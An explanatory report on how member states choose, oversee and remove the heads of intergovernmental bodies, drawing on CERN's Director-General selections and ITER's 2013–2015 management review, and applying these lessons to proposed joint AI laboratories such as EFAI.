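# Appointing, overseeing and removing the director of an intergovernmental AI project

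## What the head of an intergovernmental body does and to whom they answer

An intergovernmental organization is a body that several states create by treaty to do a job together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory on the border of Switzerland and France, runs accelerators that no single member could afford. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the response to epidemics. One person runs each organization day to day. That person may be called Director-General, Secretary-General, Managing Director or Executive Director, and the common term for all of these is "executive head". The member states choose and supervise the executive head, and under some treaties they can also dismiss the head.

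### The parts of a treaty body

The founding treaty, which may be called a convention, statute, constitution or charter, defines the organization's purpose, its organs and their powers. Member states pay contributions and send representatives to a governing body, where each state usually has one vote. Large organizations often have both an assembly of all members, which meets once a year, and a smaller board, which meets more often. Either way, the representatives meet a few times a year, for some days at a time. Between meetings, the executive head and the staff run the organization.

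CERN has a fairly simple version of this structure. Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* describes a Council of member states that makes the major decisions and a Director-General who manages the laboratory under the Council's supervision. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, adds that each member state sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, who share a single vote. When Favre wrote, CERN had 22 member states, and therefore 44 delegates. It employed about 3,200 people and hosted some 13,000 more, mostly scientists from other institutions. The delegates meet only periodically and cannot follow the work of so many people, so the Council has committees that look more closely. A Finance Committee advises on money and approves the award of contracts, a Scientific Policy Committee advises on priorities, and an Audit Committee advises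 on whether risk management and internal controls are adequate. External auditors also examine the organization.

### What the head controls

The governing body is formally supreme, but in practice the head holds much of the power, starting with hiring. Favre notes that CERN's Council appoints directors and department heads on the Director-General's proposal. The head of an international organization normally appoints lower-level staff without asking the member states. This gives the head a team that can work together, but it also means that the people best placed to warn the governing body of a problem often owe their posts, and their next promotion, to the person they would be complaining about.

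The governing body approves a budget and the head spends it. Budget lines are broad, so the head decides which team grows, which purchase waits and which problem gets attention first. Requiring a committee to approve large contracts, as CERN does, limits the head's discretion but does not remove it.

The head also shapes the programme of work. CERN's Director-General prepares the scientific, technical and administrative proposals on which the Council decides. Delegates can amend or reject a proposal, but they rarely bring a detailed plan of their own, so rejecting the head's plan usually leaves them without one.

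The head's least visible power is over information. CERN's Director-General is also the secretary of the Council, and the secretary of such a body normally circulates its papers and keeps its records. The governing body therefore learns most of what it knows about the organization from the person it is meant to supervise. Auditors give it a second source, but mainly on accounts and controls. They are less able to judge whether a technical schedule is realistic or whether the staff privately think the project is failing.

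### The duty to take no government's instructions

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter (1945) forbids the Secretary-General and UN employees to ask for or accept orders from governments or anyone else outside the organization, a rule with no close parallel in a national civil service. The same article commits member states not to try to influence these officials in their work. The founding treaties of the WHO and the IAEA contain very similar clauses.

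The head still answers to the member states as a group, but not to any one of them. The head must follow a resolution that the governing body adopts by its proper procedure, but need not follow instructions that a minister of the largest contributor gives by telephone. The difficult cases arise when one powerful state gathers a majority to adopt its own wishes as a collective decision.

Legal privileges support the duty. Favre lists those that protect CERN's independent functioning: national courts have no jurisdiction over the organization and its personnel, its premises are inviolable, and its staff pay an internal tax on their salaries instead of national income tax. A government that could arrest the head, search the offices or tax the staff at will would have a good deal of influence over all of them. But immunity also prevents police and courts from examining what the head does in office,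 so the governing body has to do it. At the United Nations, for instance, the Secretary-General can lift a staff member's immunity, but only the Security Council can lift the Secretary-General's.

Some governments have doubted that such independence is possible. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with a committee of three, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states, arguing that no individual could be neutral between the blocs. Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General at the time, replied in a lecture at Oxford in 1961. He granted that officials have sympathies like anyone else, but argued that they can recognise these sympathies, keep them out of decisions and act on the principles the members have agreed. The committee was never created, and it would probably have brought the deadlock between the blocs into the executive.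 Khrushchev's doubt persists, and a state that does not believe in impartial officials will want a head from its own side, or at least one it can remove.

### One agent, many principals

Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (an owner, a client, a government) hands a task to an agent, who knows more about the work and may have different goals. The principal cannot observe everything the agent does, so it has to rely on results, which may come late, and on reports, which the agent may have written. The usual remedies are to choose the agent carefully, reward good work, monitor the work, and end the arrangement if it goes badly.

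An executive head may have anywhere from seven to nearly two hundred principals, rather than the one in the textbook case, and they disagree about what the head should do.

When many states share the benefits of supervising an organization, supervision is weaker even if they all act in good faith. Suppose 30 states share an organization's costs equally, and a thorough inquiry into its spending would cost one state €1 million in staff time but save the members €10 million in total. The inquiry is worthwhile for the group, but the state that conducts it gets back only a thirtieth of the savings, about €333,000, and so loses money. Each state therefore has reason to wait for another to do it. One solution is a standing audit committee with a shared budget, so that every member pays for the checking.

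Disagreement among members also gives the head room to manoeuvre. A head who has lost the confidence of some members can seek protection from others, and states that like the head's policies may overlook poor management. But a competent head can lose the job for faithfully carrying out a mandate that an influential member has come to regret. A vote on a head's future therefore seldom reflects performance alone. Any state can also act without a vote, by withholding its contribution, threatening to leave or refusing to cooperate. The UN Charter has no clause for dismissing a Secretary-General, yet the first, Trygve Lie, announced his resignation in 1952 after the Soviet Union, angered by his stance on the Korean War, had refused to deal with him for almost two years.

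Every arrangement for controlling a head therefore involves a tradeoff between independence and accountability. If states can dismiss the head easily, they can also put pressure on the head. They may never need to carry out the threat, because a head who wants to stay will work out what the powerful members expect. Ruling out dismissal makes pressure harder to apply, but it may also keep a head who hides failures or abuses staff in office until the term ends. Independence is useful only if the head uses it for the organization's purposes, and states cannot be certain of that when they make the appointment.

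Member states have several controls over the head. Selection rules set who may nominate candidates, who votes and by what majority. Selection is the easiest time to avoid a bad head, but it is also when candidates try hardest to please, and states tend to bargain over nationality as well as ability. The length of the term determines how long a mistake lasts. If reappointment is allowed, a head who hopes for another term has a reason to please those who vote. A single nonrenewable term removes that reason, but it also gives the head less to lose by ignoring them.

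The governing body supervises the head in office through budgets, reports, audits, inquiries and anything else that gives it information the head has not filtered. The other controls largely depend on this supervision, because states that don't know what has happened cannot have a good reason to dismiss the head or refuse a second term.

Treaties differ widely on dismissal, the last means of controlling the head. Removal at will lets the governing body act without giving a reason. Removal for cause requires stated grounds, such as serious misconduct, and usually a hearing, which protects the head from being dismissed on a pretext but takes time. Even if the vote looks lawful, a tribunal may later rule the dismissal unlawful. The ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes of many international organizations, did so in 2003 after the chemical weapons organization dismissed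 its Director-General, José Bustani. After a dismissal, an acting head must run the organization until the states agree on a successor, and that person may not have been elected.

### Two ways to count two-thirds

Treaties that require more than a simple majority to appoint or dismiss a head usually require two-thirds. How demanding that threshold is depends on whether it is counted from all members or only from those present and voting.

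In a hypothetical organization with 30 members, 16 states vote to dismiss the head, six vote against, five abstain and three are absent. If dismissal requires two-thirds of members present and voting, only the 22 yes and no votes count. Two-thirds of 22 is 14.67, so the motion needs 15 votes and passes. If dismissal requires two-thirds of all members, the motion needs 20 votes no matter how many states attend, so it fails by four.

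When the majority is counted from all members, an abstention or absence has the effect of a vote against dismissal. Eleven of the 30 states can therefore save a head by doing nothing, without having to defend the head in public. When only votes for and against are counted, the head's supporters must actually vote no, and a small group can win if enough states don't vote. If all 30 members attended and 18 abstained, eight votes to four would be enough to dismiss. Governments often abstain when a powerful ally wants a dismissal that they think is unjustified, and those abstentions protect the head only under the first rule.

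### Joint AI projects

Governments and researchers have proposed that states develop or study advanced AI systems together. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, treats international joint research as one of seven institutional models and leaves open whether such bodies should decide by consensus or by simple majority. Chatham House describes a "CERN for AI" as an increasingly prominent idea, and its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build the technology as well as govern it. The head of a joint AI project would have daily access to powerful systems that the governing body sees only through reports. That access could include the model weights, the numbers learned in training that allow anyone with a copy to run the model.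 Visiting a data centre would not show delegates what a model can do or whether someone has copied it, whereas visiting an accelerator tunnel shows them how far construction has got.

No project of this kind was operating by early December 2026. The closest was a plan to build a non-profit research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on December 2. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the first phase will have more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million of that over five years, and the states plan to add 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year.

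Most of the institution does not exist yet. The states need a legal consortium to share their computing power, and the Commission has promised only to speed up its approval. The Polish daily Super Express, in *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, reports that the partners are preparing a separate entity to run the laboratory and plan to begin operations in 2027. According to *IA*, an article in the Luxembourg business magazine Paperjam, each state's contribution is also undecided. Super Express writes that a scientific advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leadership and set its first directions. Because so much of the money comes from companies, the future head may well find that companies expect a say alongside the seven governments. The laboratory's commitment to open science should leave its head with fewer secrets to keep than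 the head of a closed programme would have.

Other initiatives from the same autumn are less like an intergovernmental AI project. In October CERN and the French company Mistral agreed to develop a specialized model for reconstructing particle collisions, but CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* gives no budget or timeline. The European Commission's RAISE scheme collects pledges of computing capacity, models and data for researchers but creates no common laboratory, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards for the most advanced models and enable verification. Their statement did not create one, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World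 leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Such an institution would also need an executive head, whose role would be closer to that of the head of an inspectorate than a laboratory director.

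## CERN: how member states choose and reappoint a laboratory's Director-General

Mark Thomson, a British particle physicist, became CERN's seventeenth Director-General on 1 January 2026. The Council had opened the search in March 2024. It formed a search committee, advertised the post, chose from three finalists, voted formally and gave Thomson a year to prepare. Recent successions at CERN have gone smoothly, which makes the laboratory an attractive model for other joint projects. Its treaty also lets the member states dismiss a Director-General without giving a reason, though they did not do so in 2001, when the laboratory's largest project ran far over budget.

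### From search committee to vote

The first step was to form a Search Committee, which had eleven voting members according to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Sixteenth Session of the Council* (2024). Five of them, a slight minority, served because of their office: the Council's President, its two Vice-Presidents, and the chairs of the Finance Committee and the Scientific Policy Committee. The Scientific Policy Committee chose four physicists, and the Council added two external members. The head of human resources at ESO, the European astronomy organization, advised without a vote.

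At the same session, the Council approved a candidate profile before it received any applications. In the vacancy notice, CERN asked for a high reputation in particle physics or a related field, experience of running a large project or organization, and the ability to build consensus among governments and within the laboratory. Candidates had until the end of May to apply. Agreeing on the criteria first makes it harder for a state to change them later to suit its own candidate.

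Governments can still put names forward. CERN's *Hundred and Seventy-First Session of Council* (2014) records that in June 2014 the chair of the Search Committee, Tatsuya Nakada, brought the Council a preliminary list of qualified candidates, and the Belgian, Norwegian and Swedish delegations proposed additional names. The Council then closed the list and asked the committee to choose a shortlist of three by early August. It also reserved a day in November for a special session, in case the delegations could not agree on one person in September. Some of these details may have changed since, because a revised procedure was on the agenda in CERN's *Council* (2015).

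The 2024 search also ended with three candidates. Physics World's *UK particle physicist Mark Thomson selected as next CERN boss* reports that the other two besides Thomson were Robbert Dijkgraaf, a theoretical physicist and former Dutch science minister, and the Greek particle physicist Paris Sphicas. Under CERN's rules of procedure (CERN 2023), papers on appointments are normally confidential and the minutes of closed sessions record only the conclusions, so any questioning of the candidates stays private. This makes it easier for a sitting minister or laboratory director to apply, and for a delegation to give up its favourite without embarrassment. But outsiders cannot tell whether the delegations compared the candidates' abilities or bargained over nationality.

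The Council selected Thomson on 6 November 2024 and legally appointed him five weeks later. In CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twentieth Session of the Council* (2024), the President reports that the delegations had reached "convergence" on Thomson. The Council then appointed him in closed session for a term from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2030. The delegations settle on one person before the binding vote, so its outcome is hardly in doubt. The unanimous votes for Thomson's predecessor, Fabiola Gianotti, in 2014 and 2019 are therefore weak evidence of how many states had initially preferred someone else.

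### Seventeen votes to appoint or dismiss

Article VI of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires a two-thirds majority of all member states to appoint or dismiss a Director-General. The table of majorities in the Council's current rules confirms this. Slovenia became the 25th member in June 2025, so either decision now needs 17 votes in favour, and nine states can block it.

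The article lists no grounds for dismissal and requires no hearing, so member states can remove the Director-General at will, though the voting threshold is high. Members that contribute more money get no extra votes, so the largest contributors cannot dismiss a Director-General by themselves or keep one in office if 17 smaller members vote for removal.

Member states that have lost confidence in the Director-General can apply pressure more easily by voting against the budget the Director-General proposes. The Council adopts the budget by two-thirds of the states represented and voting. If all 25 vote, nine can defeat it, whereas dismissing the Director-General would take 17. A minority can therefore do a good deal of damage without a vote on dismissal.

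The Council could consider a dismissal fairly quickly. Under CERN's rules, the President or any five member states can call an extraordinary session, normally with ten days' notice. The decision would need a written proposal unless no state objected to going without one. The rules require a secret ballot for appointments but not for dismissals, so the vote would be open unless two states asked for secrecy. This could matter a great deal if a powerful member were pushing for the dismissal, since a secret ballot would let smaller states oppose it without revealing their votes.

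CERN's rules are awkward when a Director-General faces dismissal because, read literally, they would have the Director-General help organize the Council meeting and attend it. As the Council's secretary, the Director-General sends out the notices and receives proposed amendments. The President prepares the agenda in consultation with the Director-General, and a state that wants a Council paper prepared must write to both of them a month in advance. The Convention also has the Director-General attend every Council meeting, without a vote.

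In practice the President can submit the paper, and CERN's conflict-of-interest policy would presumably keep the Director-General out of the discussion. But the rules provide a stand-in only for a President with a conflict of interest, not for the Director-General as secretary. A new organization could avoid the problem by giving its governing body a secretary who does not report to the executive head.

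When the post is vacant, Article VI also allows the Council to postpone choosing a permanent head and appoint someone to act in the meantime, with whatever powers it decides. After Director-General Cornelis Bakker died in a plane crash in 1960, John Adams, who had led the construction of CERN's newest accelerator, ran the laboratory until Victor Weisskopf took over in 1961.

### The year as designate

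Thomson spent 2025 as Director-General Designate while Gianotti remained in charge. The vacancy notice had offered the successor a position at CERN for that year to consult people and get to know the organization. Gianotti had done the same in 2015, working alongside her predecessor, Rolf-Dieter Heuer.

Much of the year goes into choosing a management team, and the Council shares power over these appointments. It can appoint only directors whom the Director-General proposes, and each appointment needs the votes of two-thirds of all member states, which is 17.

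The same rule applies to dismissal. The Council cannot remove a director whom the head wants to keep, and a head who wants to remove a director for telling delegates about a problem has to persuade 17 governments. Senior managers therefore have more protection than if the head could dismiss them alone, but it is temporary because their terms usually end with the head's and the next head proposes a new team.

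Thomson's *CERN management structure for 2026–2030, part 2* reports that the Council approved his nominations in June 2025, including those of five directors. One of the five, Ursula Bassler, had been President of the Council from 2019 to 2021. In September the Council appointed thirteen department heads, as Thomson had proposed, according to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Third Session of the Council* (2025). Their terms, like his, run to the end of 2030. If the Council dismissed him before then, an acting head would still have a complete management team.

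When Gianotti was Director-General designate, the Council's delegations influenced her choice of directors before she made formal proposals, when she could still take their advice without losing a vote. According to CERN's records, the Council endorsed her top-level structure and approved one director at a session in early 2015. It wanted candidates for two other posts to apply through external vacancy notices, and delegations would send her suggestions for a fourth. By September she had a full list, which the Council approved unanimously.

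### Five years by custom

The Convention requires only that the Council appoint a Director-General "for a defined period". The customary term is five years, but the Council has departed from it several times. Herwig Schopper served eight years, from 1981 to 1988, and Heuer served seven, from 2009 to 2015. Gianotti then served two full terms, from 2016 to 2025.

All three long tenures coincided with work on a large machine. Schopper's tenure covered most of the construction of the Large Electron–Positron Collider, then CERN's biggest accelerator. Heuer's two extra years included a long shutdown of that collider's successor, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and its restart at higher energy in 2015. Keeping the same Director-General through such work would be a sensible reason to extend a term, though for Schopper and Heuer this reason is inferred from the dates.

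When the Council selected Gianotti again in November 2019, its President at the time, Bassler, explained the choice by praising her leadership and experience, according to Research Professional News' *Europe’s particle physics lab making Fabiola Gianotti first director-general to serve full*. Gianotti described the second term as crucial for laying the foundations of CERN's future projects, which included upgrading the LHC and planning its replacement. CERN (2019) noted that it had never before appointed a Director-General for a full second term.

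The Council considered other candidates before reappointing Fabiola Gianotti. In March 2019 it formed a search committee and approved an advertisement for the post, according to CERN's *Hundred and Ninety-Second Session of the Council* (2019). *CERN Council appoints Fabiola Gianotti for second term of office* (2019), from the Italian research network GARR, names her two rivals as Norbert Holtkamp and Tatsuya Nakada. Nakada had chaired the search that led to her first appointment.

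An open search lets delegations compare the incumbent with other candidates, so they don't have to reject a colleague without knowing who the replacement might be, as they would in a yes-or-no vote on renewal. The incumbent still has an advantage in an open search, having spent years working with the people who will vote.

The 2024 notice advertised the post for "a single fixed period of five years". If the Council keeps to that, Thomson will have no second term to campaign for when it considers the next large accelerator, a decision now planned for June 2028. But the limit is only in the job advertisement, so 17 states could still reappoint him under Article VI. Gianotti's reappointment suggests that they might if a project seemed to need continuity. Drafters who want a single nonrenewable term to last should put it in the founding treaty, which is much harder to change (at CERN, an amendment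 needs every member's written acceptance).

### The cost overrun of 2001

CERN's most serious test of supervision in recent decades came during the construction of the LHC. The Council had approved the accelerator in the 1990s at about 2.6 billion Swiss francs. In September 2001 the Director-General, Luciano Maiani, told the member states that a review of the remaining costs had found an overrun of about 480 million francs, or roughly 18 per cent, on the machine alone. The experiments and computing also needed more money. Some of the causes predated Maiani, who took office in 1999. In 1996 the member states had cut their contributions and approved a plan with almost no reserve for unexpected costs.

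The Council kept him in office and appointed an External Review Committee under Robert Aymar, a French physicist then leading the design of the international fusion reactor ITER. In June 2002 the committee reported that the accelerator was technically sound but that there were serious weaknesses in cost control, contract management and financial reporting. The Council had lacked this information because the management it relied on did not itself know what the machine would cost.

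CERN then moved staff and money from other research to the LHC and introduced a system that compared spending with the work completed. It also borrowed from the European Investment Bank and postponed the start of the accelerator, which first circulated protons in September 2008. Maiani finished his term at the end of 2003, and Aymar, who had chaired the review, succeeded him.

The Council had reasonable grounds for keeping Maiani. He had about 27 months left when he reported the overrun, and a permanent replacement chosen through a normal CERN search would have arrived only shortly before he was due to leave. Maiani had also brought the figures to the Council himself, so dismissing him would have encouraged later Directors-General to hide bad news. By waiting, the Council could use the review's findings when choosing his successor.

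The episode is weaker evidence for patience with a dishonest head, such as one who conceals an overrun or obstructs reviewers. Maiani's failing, so far as it was his, was poor control of costs. The harm was delay and lost research, which the members could repair with money. The Council could also safely leave him in office because he had accepted the review and was carrying out its recommendations.

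CERN now reviews the cost and schedule of the LHC's current upgrade, the High-Luminosity LHC, while the work is under way. In 2024 the Council heard that the latest review had found excellent progress in all technical areas. Each year the Council also votes on the accounts and grants the Director-General "discharge", formally accepting how the head handled the year's finances. It last did so in June 2026, according to CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026). The vote gives members a regular chance to object, but a vote on the previous year's accounts would probably miss a problem like the one in 2001, which lay in the cost of future work.

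### How much depends on the science

The usual explanation for CERN's smooth successions is that its members share scientific aims and that particle physics has little military value. Article II of the Convention supports the second point, since it excludes work for military requirements and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. A Director-General therefore controls few secrets, and a state gains prestige but no obvious strategic advantage from having one of its nationals in the post.

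CERN and its competitors are open with each other in a way that would be hard to imagine in advanced AI. At the session that launched the search for Gianotti's successor, the director of Beijing's Institute of High Energy Physics presented the design, estimated cost and schedule of China's proposed rival collider to the Council.

CERN's members share aims but do not agree on everything. CERN's preferred successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider, a 91-kilometre ring that would cost about £12 billion. Germany, one of the main contributors, publicly objected to the cost in 2024, but the Council still chose Thomson later that year. The dispute was over money, which members can divide differently or spend later, and not over which of them would control the results. Physics World quotes a Belgian delegate, Dirk Ryckbosch, as saying that Brexit never strained relations between Britain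 and the EU members at CERN.

Few of the more dangerous disputes have been between states that vote on the Director-General. CERN had to make up for a shortfall in Russian funding for its detectors after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia was not a member state and had no vote. The United States and China have no vote either. Nobody knows whether delegations would still agree on one candidate if the voters included governments that regarded each other as military threats.

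The people involved also know one another unusually well. Thomson had represented Britain on the Council since 2018. Nakada ran one search and was a candidate in the next. Bassler presided over Gianotti's reappointment and later joined Thomson's management. Delegates who have worked with a candidate for years can rely less on an interview, and this may explain the harmony as much as the formal rules do. But the supervisors belong to the same small profession as the people they oversee, and the two groups may be slow to suspect each other.

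A joint AI project could copy several of CERN's practices even if its politics differ from CERN's. It could agree on the qualifications before it sees any names, include outsiders on the search committee, require the governing body's approval for senior managers, and commission an external review when costs or schedules go wrong. It would need to be more careful with the year as designate, which at CERN is used to learn how the laboratory works, because a designate in an AI project might have access to model weights for a year before having any formal responsibility for them.

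Removal at will is the hardest provision to judge from CERN's record, because no group of members has had a strong reason to abuse it. If the head controlled an AI system with military uses, 17 of 25 governments might remove that person for reasons unrelated to performance. Nine might also block the removal of a bad head because they trusted that person with the model's weights.

Even civilian research projects can have difficult changes of leadership. ITER's members, for example, replaced their Director-General after a critical management review.

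## ITER: a critical management review and a new Director-General

ITER is an experimental reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France, designed to show that fusion can work as a source of energy. Seven members share the project: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union, which takes part through Euratom, its atomic energy community. Outside reviewers criticized both the leadership of the Director-General, Osamu Motojima of Japan, and the way the members ran the project. About fifteen months later, in March 2015, the members replaced Motojima with Bernard Bigot of France. The reactor fell further behind schedule under Bigot.

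### Seven agencies and a central organization

Europe bears 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and each of the other members 9.1 per cent, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They contribute mostly finished components rather than money, because each wants its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor. That aim shaped the division of work more than efficiency did. Science (2014) reported that six countries were making the superconducting cable for the magnets, and that Europe and South Korea were each building parts of the same 5,000-tonne vacuum vessel.

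Under the founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), each member delivers its contribution through its own "Domestic Agency", which contracts with suppliers. The central organization in France oversees the design, checks the components and assembles them. Its Director-General has authority over the central staff but not over the seven agencies. If an agency is late or refuses to pay for a design change, the Director-General can only try to persuade it.

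Such disputes were common and expensive. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, an article reposted by the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, explains that the makers of the vacuum vessel used different techniques and tolerances, and that any modification affected other components. The resulting arguments between the central organization, the members and their suppliers had already cost tens of millions of euros. In *Star power* (2015), Bigot told AFP's Pascale Mollard that some discussions had gone on for six years without resolution.

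Science reported that in a conflict with the central management, the agencies also sometimes went behind its back and put pressure on it through their countries' delegates to the ITER Council, the governing body. The Director-General answered to representatives of the same governments whose agencies he was arguing with.

The Council normally meets twice a year. It can decide many questions by a vote weighted by contributions, but it must be unanimous to appoint or replace a Director-General or to extend the term. The term is five years and can be extended once, by up to five more. Like CERN's Convention, the Agreement allows removal at will, but any single member can block it, including the Director-General's own country, whereas blocking a removal at CERN takes nine members.

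### An assessment every two years

Article 18 of the Agreement requires the Council to appoint a "Management Assessor" every two years to judge whether the central organization has been managed soundly. CERN's Council set up its review in 2001 after learning of a cost overrun, but ITER's Council has to commission one even if nothing seems to be wrong, so no member has to accuse the Director-General of anything to start an inquiry. The Director-General may also ask for an assessment after consulting the Council.

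The Council chooses the assessor and decides the scope of the assessment. The assessor may not take instructions from any member, has full access to personnel, books and records, and reports only to the Council. Article 18 does not require anyone to publish the assessment. It also gives the assessor no express right to examine the Domestic Agencies, although they spend much of the money.

The first two assessments changed little, although both were critical according to Science. *Turmoil at ITER continues* (Physics Today, 2014) reports that in 2011 an Indian team had raised many of the management problems that the next assessors found in 2013. A compulsory review can ensure that the governing body hears about a problem, but the members still have to agree to act on it.

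### The Madia report

For the third assessment the Council hired Madia & Associates, an American firm headed by William Madia, who had directed two US national laboratories. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) names his two colleagues as Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former deputy secretary of the US Department of Energy. All three came from the United States, which was threatening to leave the project. The Council accepted their findings unanimously, although their nationality might have made other members suspicious.

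Madia's team wrote that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". They found the leadership weak and lacking a sense of urgency. The central organization had too many senior managers, partly because the nationalities of its staff had to reflect the members' shares of the funding, and it did not treat the agencies' success as necessary to its own. The team also criticized the Council, where politics often swayed votes. The Council acted only on unanimous decisions, even though the Agreement allows weighted voting on many subjects, and the team found that this insistence on unanimity had a devastating effect on cost and schedule.

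Physics Today counts 11 recommendations, including the replacement of Motojima. Fusion Power Associates seems to count the call for a new "project culture" separately from the 11. The team wanted the Council to speed up the change of Director-General and find leaders with experience of large projects. It also recommended fewer senior managers, less bureaucracy, stronger systems engineering, a culture of nuclear safety and a realistic schedule. Most of these changes would have been necessary under any Director-General.

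The Council let only its own members and a few senior managers read the report, a restriction it imposed at the same meeting where it accepted the findings. The Council's chairman, the American nuclear engineer Robert Iotti, told Science that people unfamiliar with the ITER Agreement might have taken the report as proof of a major failure. The report stayed secret for no more than three weeks. The New Yorker published the executive summary on its website, and by 5 March 2014 Fusion Power Associates was offering the full report to anyone who asked.

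In April, Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the American share, threatened to eliminate the $150 million the administration had requested for the following year. The Agreement, in force since October 2007, bars members from giving notice of withdrawal during its first ten years, but a legislature can stop paying much sooner. Feinstein's subcommittee voted that summer for the United States to leave, though Congress dropped the provision from the final law. Iotti attributed the difference from 2011 to the Council's attitude, saying it had taken seriously Madia's advice to behave like a board of directors; the prospect of losing American money probably also helped.

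### Fifteen months to replace a Director-General

The Council received the assessment at a meeting that ended on 21 November 2013, according to ITER Organization's *ITER Council takes important management and technical decisions* (2013). At an extraordinary session on 13 February 2014, it approved reforms in response to all the recommendations. It chose Bigot as its nominee in November 2014 and appointed him on 5 March 2015, fifteen and a half months after receiving the assessment.

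Although the Council had accepted advice to speed up the change of Director-General, Motojima left at most four months before his five-year term was due to end in June 2015. He had about 19 months left when the Council received the report, and he served 15 of them.

The delay caused problems. In early 2014 Motojima and his senior managers proposed a reorganization, which the Council endorsed only "temporarily" because it was not convinced it was the final answer. Motojima also began work on a new schedule, due in June 2015, but Bigot postponed it to November because he was unwilling to stand behind an estimate so soon after taking office. A governing body that has decided to replace the executive head may therefore do better to appoint an acting head at once than to let the outgoing one plan work that a successor will have to carry out.

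Officially, Motojima was not dismissed. The ITER Organization's announcement, *Bernard Bigot is the new ITER Director-General* (2015), calls the change an "early handover" and attributes it to the project's move from design to full construction. It does not mention a resignation either. Motojima had earlier told Physics Today that he agreed with all the recommendations, including the one to replace him. He said he was pleased with the Council's decision, and one of Bigot's first acts was to make him Director-General Emeritus.

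The members most likely eased Motojima out by agreement. Japan could have vetoed both his replacement and Bigot's appointment. It had a special interest in the post because the other members had given it the right to name the first Director-General, Kaname Ikeda, after it lost the contest to host the reactor. They extended this right when Motojima succeeded Ikeda in 2010. A courteous exit near the end of Motojima's term would have made it easier for Japan to give up the post.

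### What Bigot asked for

Bigot had run France's atomic energy commission and had represented France in its dealings with ITER since 2008. According to Mollard, he told the Council that he would take the job only if everyone agreed that change was necessary, and argued that a chief executive must be able to make decisions and have them carried out. Bigot (2015) later told an American audience that he had accepted on the basis of an action plan and a pledge of support from the members. Neither account makes clear which powers he demanded and which he only proposed, but the Council endorsed his plan on the day it appointed him.

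Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015) reports that Bigot obtained the authority to make any technical decision he believed to be in the project's interest. A new Executive Project Board brought him together with the heads of the seven agencies so that they could settle most disputes directly. He still could not command the agencies, but if an agency head continued to disagree with him about a change, the Council would decide within what Bigot called "a very limited time frame". This meant the agencies could no longer hold up a decision indefinitely.

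The Council also agreed to a reserve fund, worth several per cent of the cost of the components, which Bigot could use at his discretion. An agency that had to alter a component might be entitled to compensation, and previously the Director-General could spend very little on this without the Council's approval. Mollard reported in late May 2015 that the project still had no reserve, but Bigot listed one under his control that December. Finally, he could choose senior staff on merit regardless of nationality, and needed the Council's approval only for his two deputies.

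Bigot had the most bargaining power before he accepted the job, because the members had already spent a year looking for someone and would have had to start again if he refused. The Council could grant these powers without amending the Agreement; an amendment would have needed all seven members to ratify it. A later Council could also take the powers back without an amendment.

The Council also began to watch the new Director-General more closely. In November 2015 it approved a schedule for the next two years, with 29 milestones to check progress against. It ordered an independent review of his longer-term schedule, budget and staffing plan before adopting a new baseline, the official plan for scope, schedule and cost.

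### The head or the structure

Some of the criticism concerned Motojima himself. People who had worked closely with ITER officials told Science that he insisted on consensus and met daily with a group of Japanese staff outside the normal management structure. Motojima complained to Physics Today that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified people regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had always been able to do so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure.

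But Iotti did not put all the blame on Motojima. He told Science that the report could be read as an indictment of Motojima, "but one should also look at the obstacles in his path", some of which were outside his control. He added that the members had built inefficiencies into the project with their full consent. As chairman, Iotti had some reason to protect a Director-General still in office, but he was also admitting that the Council and the governments it represented were at fault.

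The agencies had problems too. *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (Research Professional News, 2013) describes an Ernst & Young study, commissioned by the European Parliament, that found "cumbersome" decision-making at Fusion for Energy, the European agency. Motojima did not run that agency and could not have reformed it.

The members brought in Motojima in 2010 as part of an earlier management overhaul, but the schedule kept slipping, which is also evidence that the structure mattered. The effect of the 2015 change is harder to judge because the Council replaced the Director-General and expanded the powers of the post at the same time. Any improvement could have come from Bigot's ability, his new authority, or the project's move into construction, when progress is easier to see.

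ITER Organization's *Bernard Bigot accepts a second term* (2019) reports that the Council voted unanimously in January 2019 to give Bigot a second term as Director-General, citing the project's strong performance. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* reports that project leaders first warned in 2020 that the planned 2025 start was unachievable. Engineers then found misaligned surfaces on the vessel sections and defective cooling pipes on the thermal shields around them. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026), ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and had to lift a section of the reactor back out of its pit.

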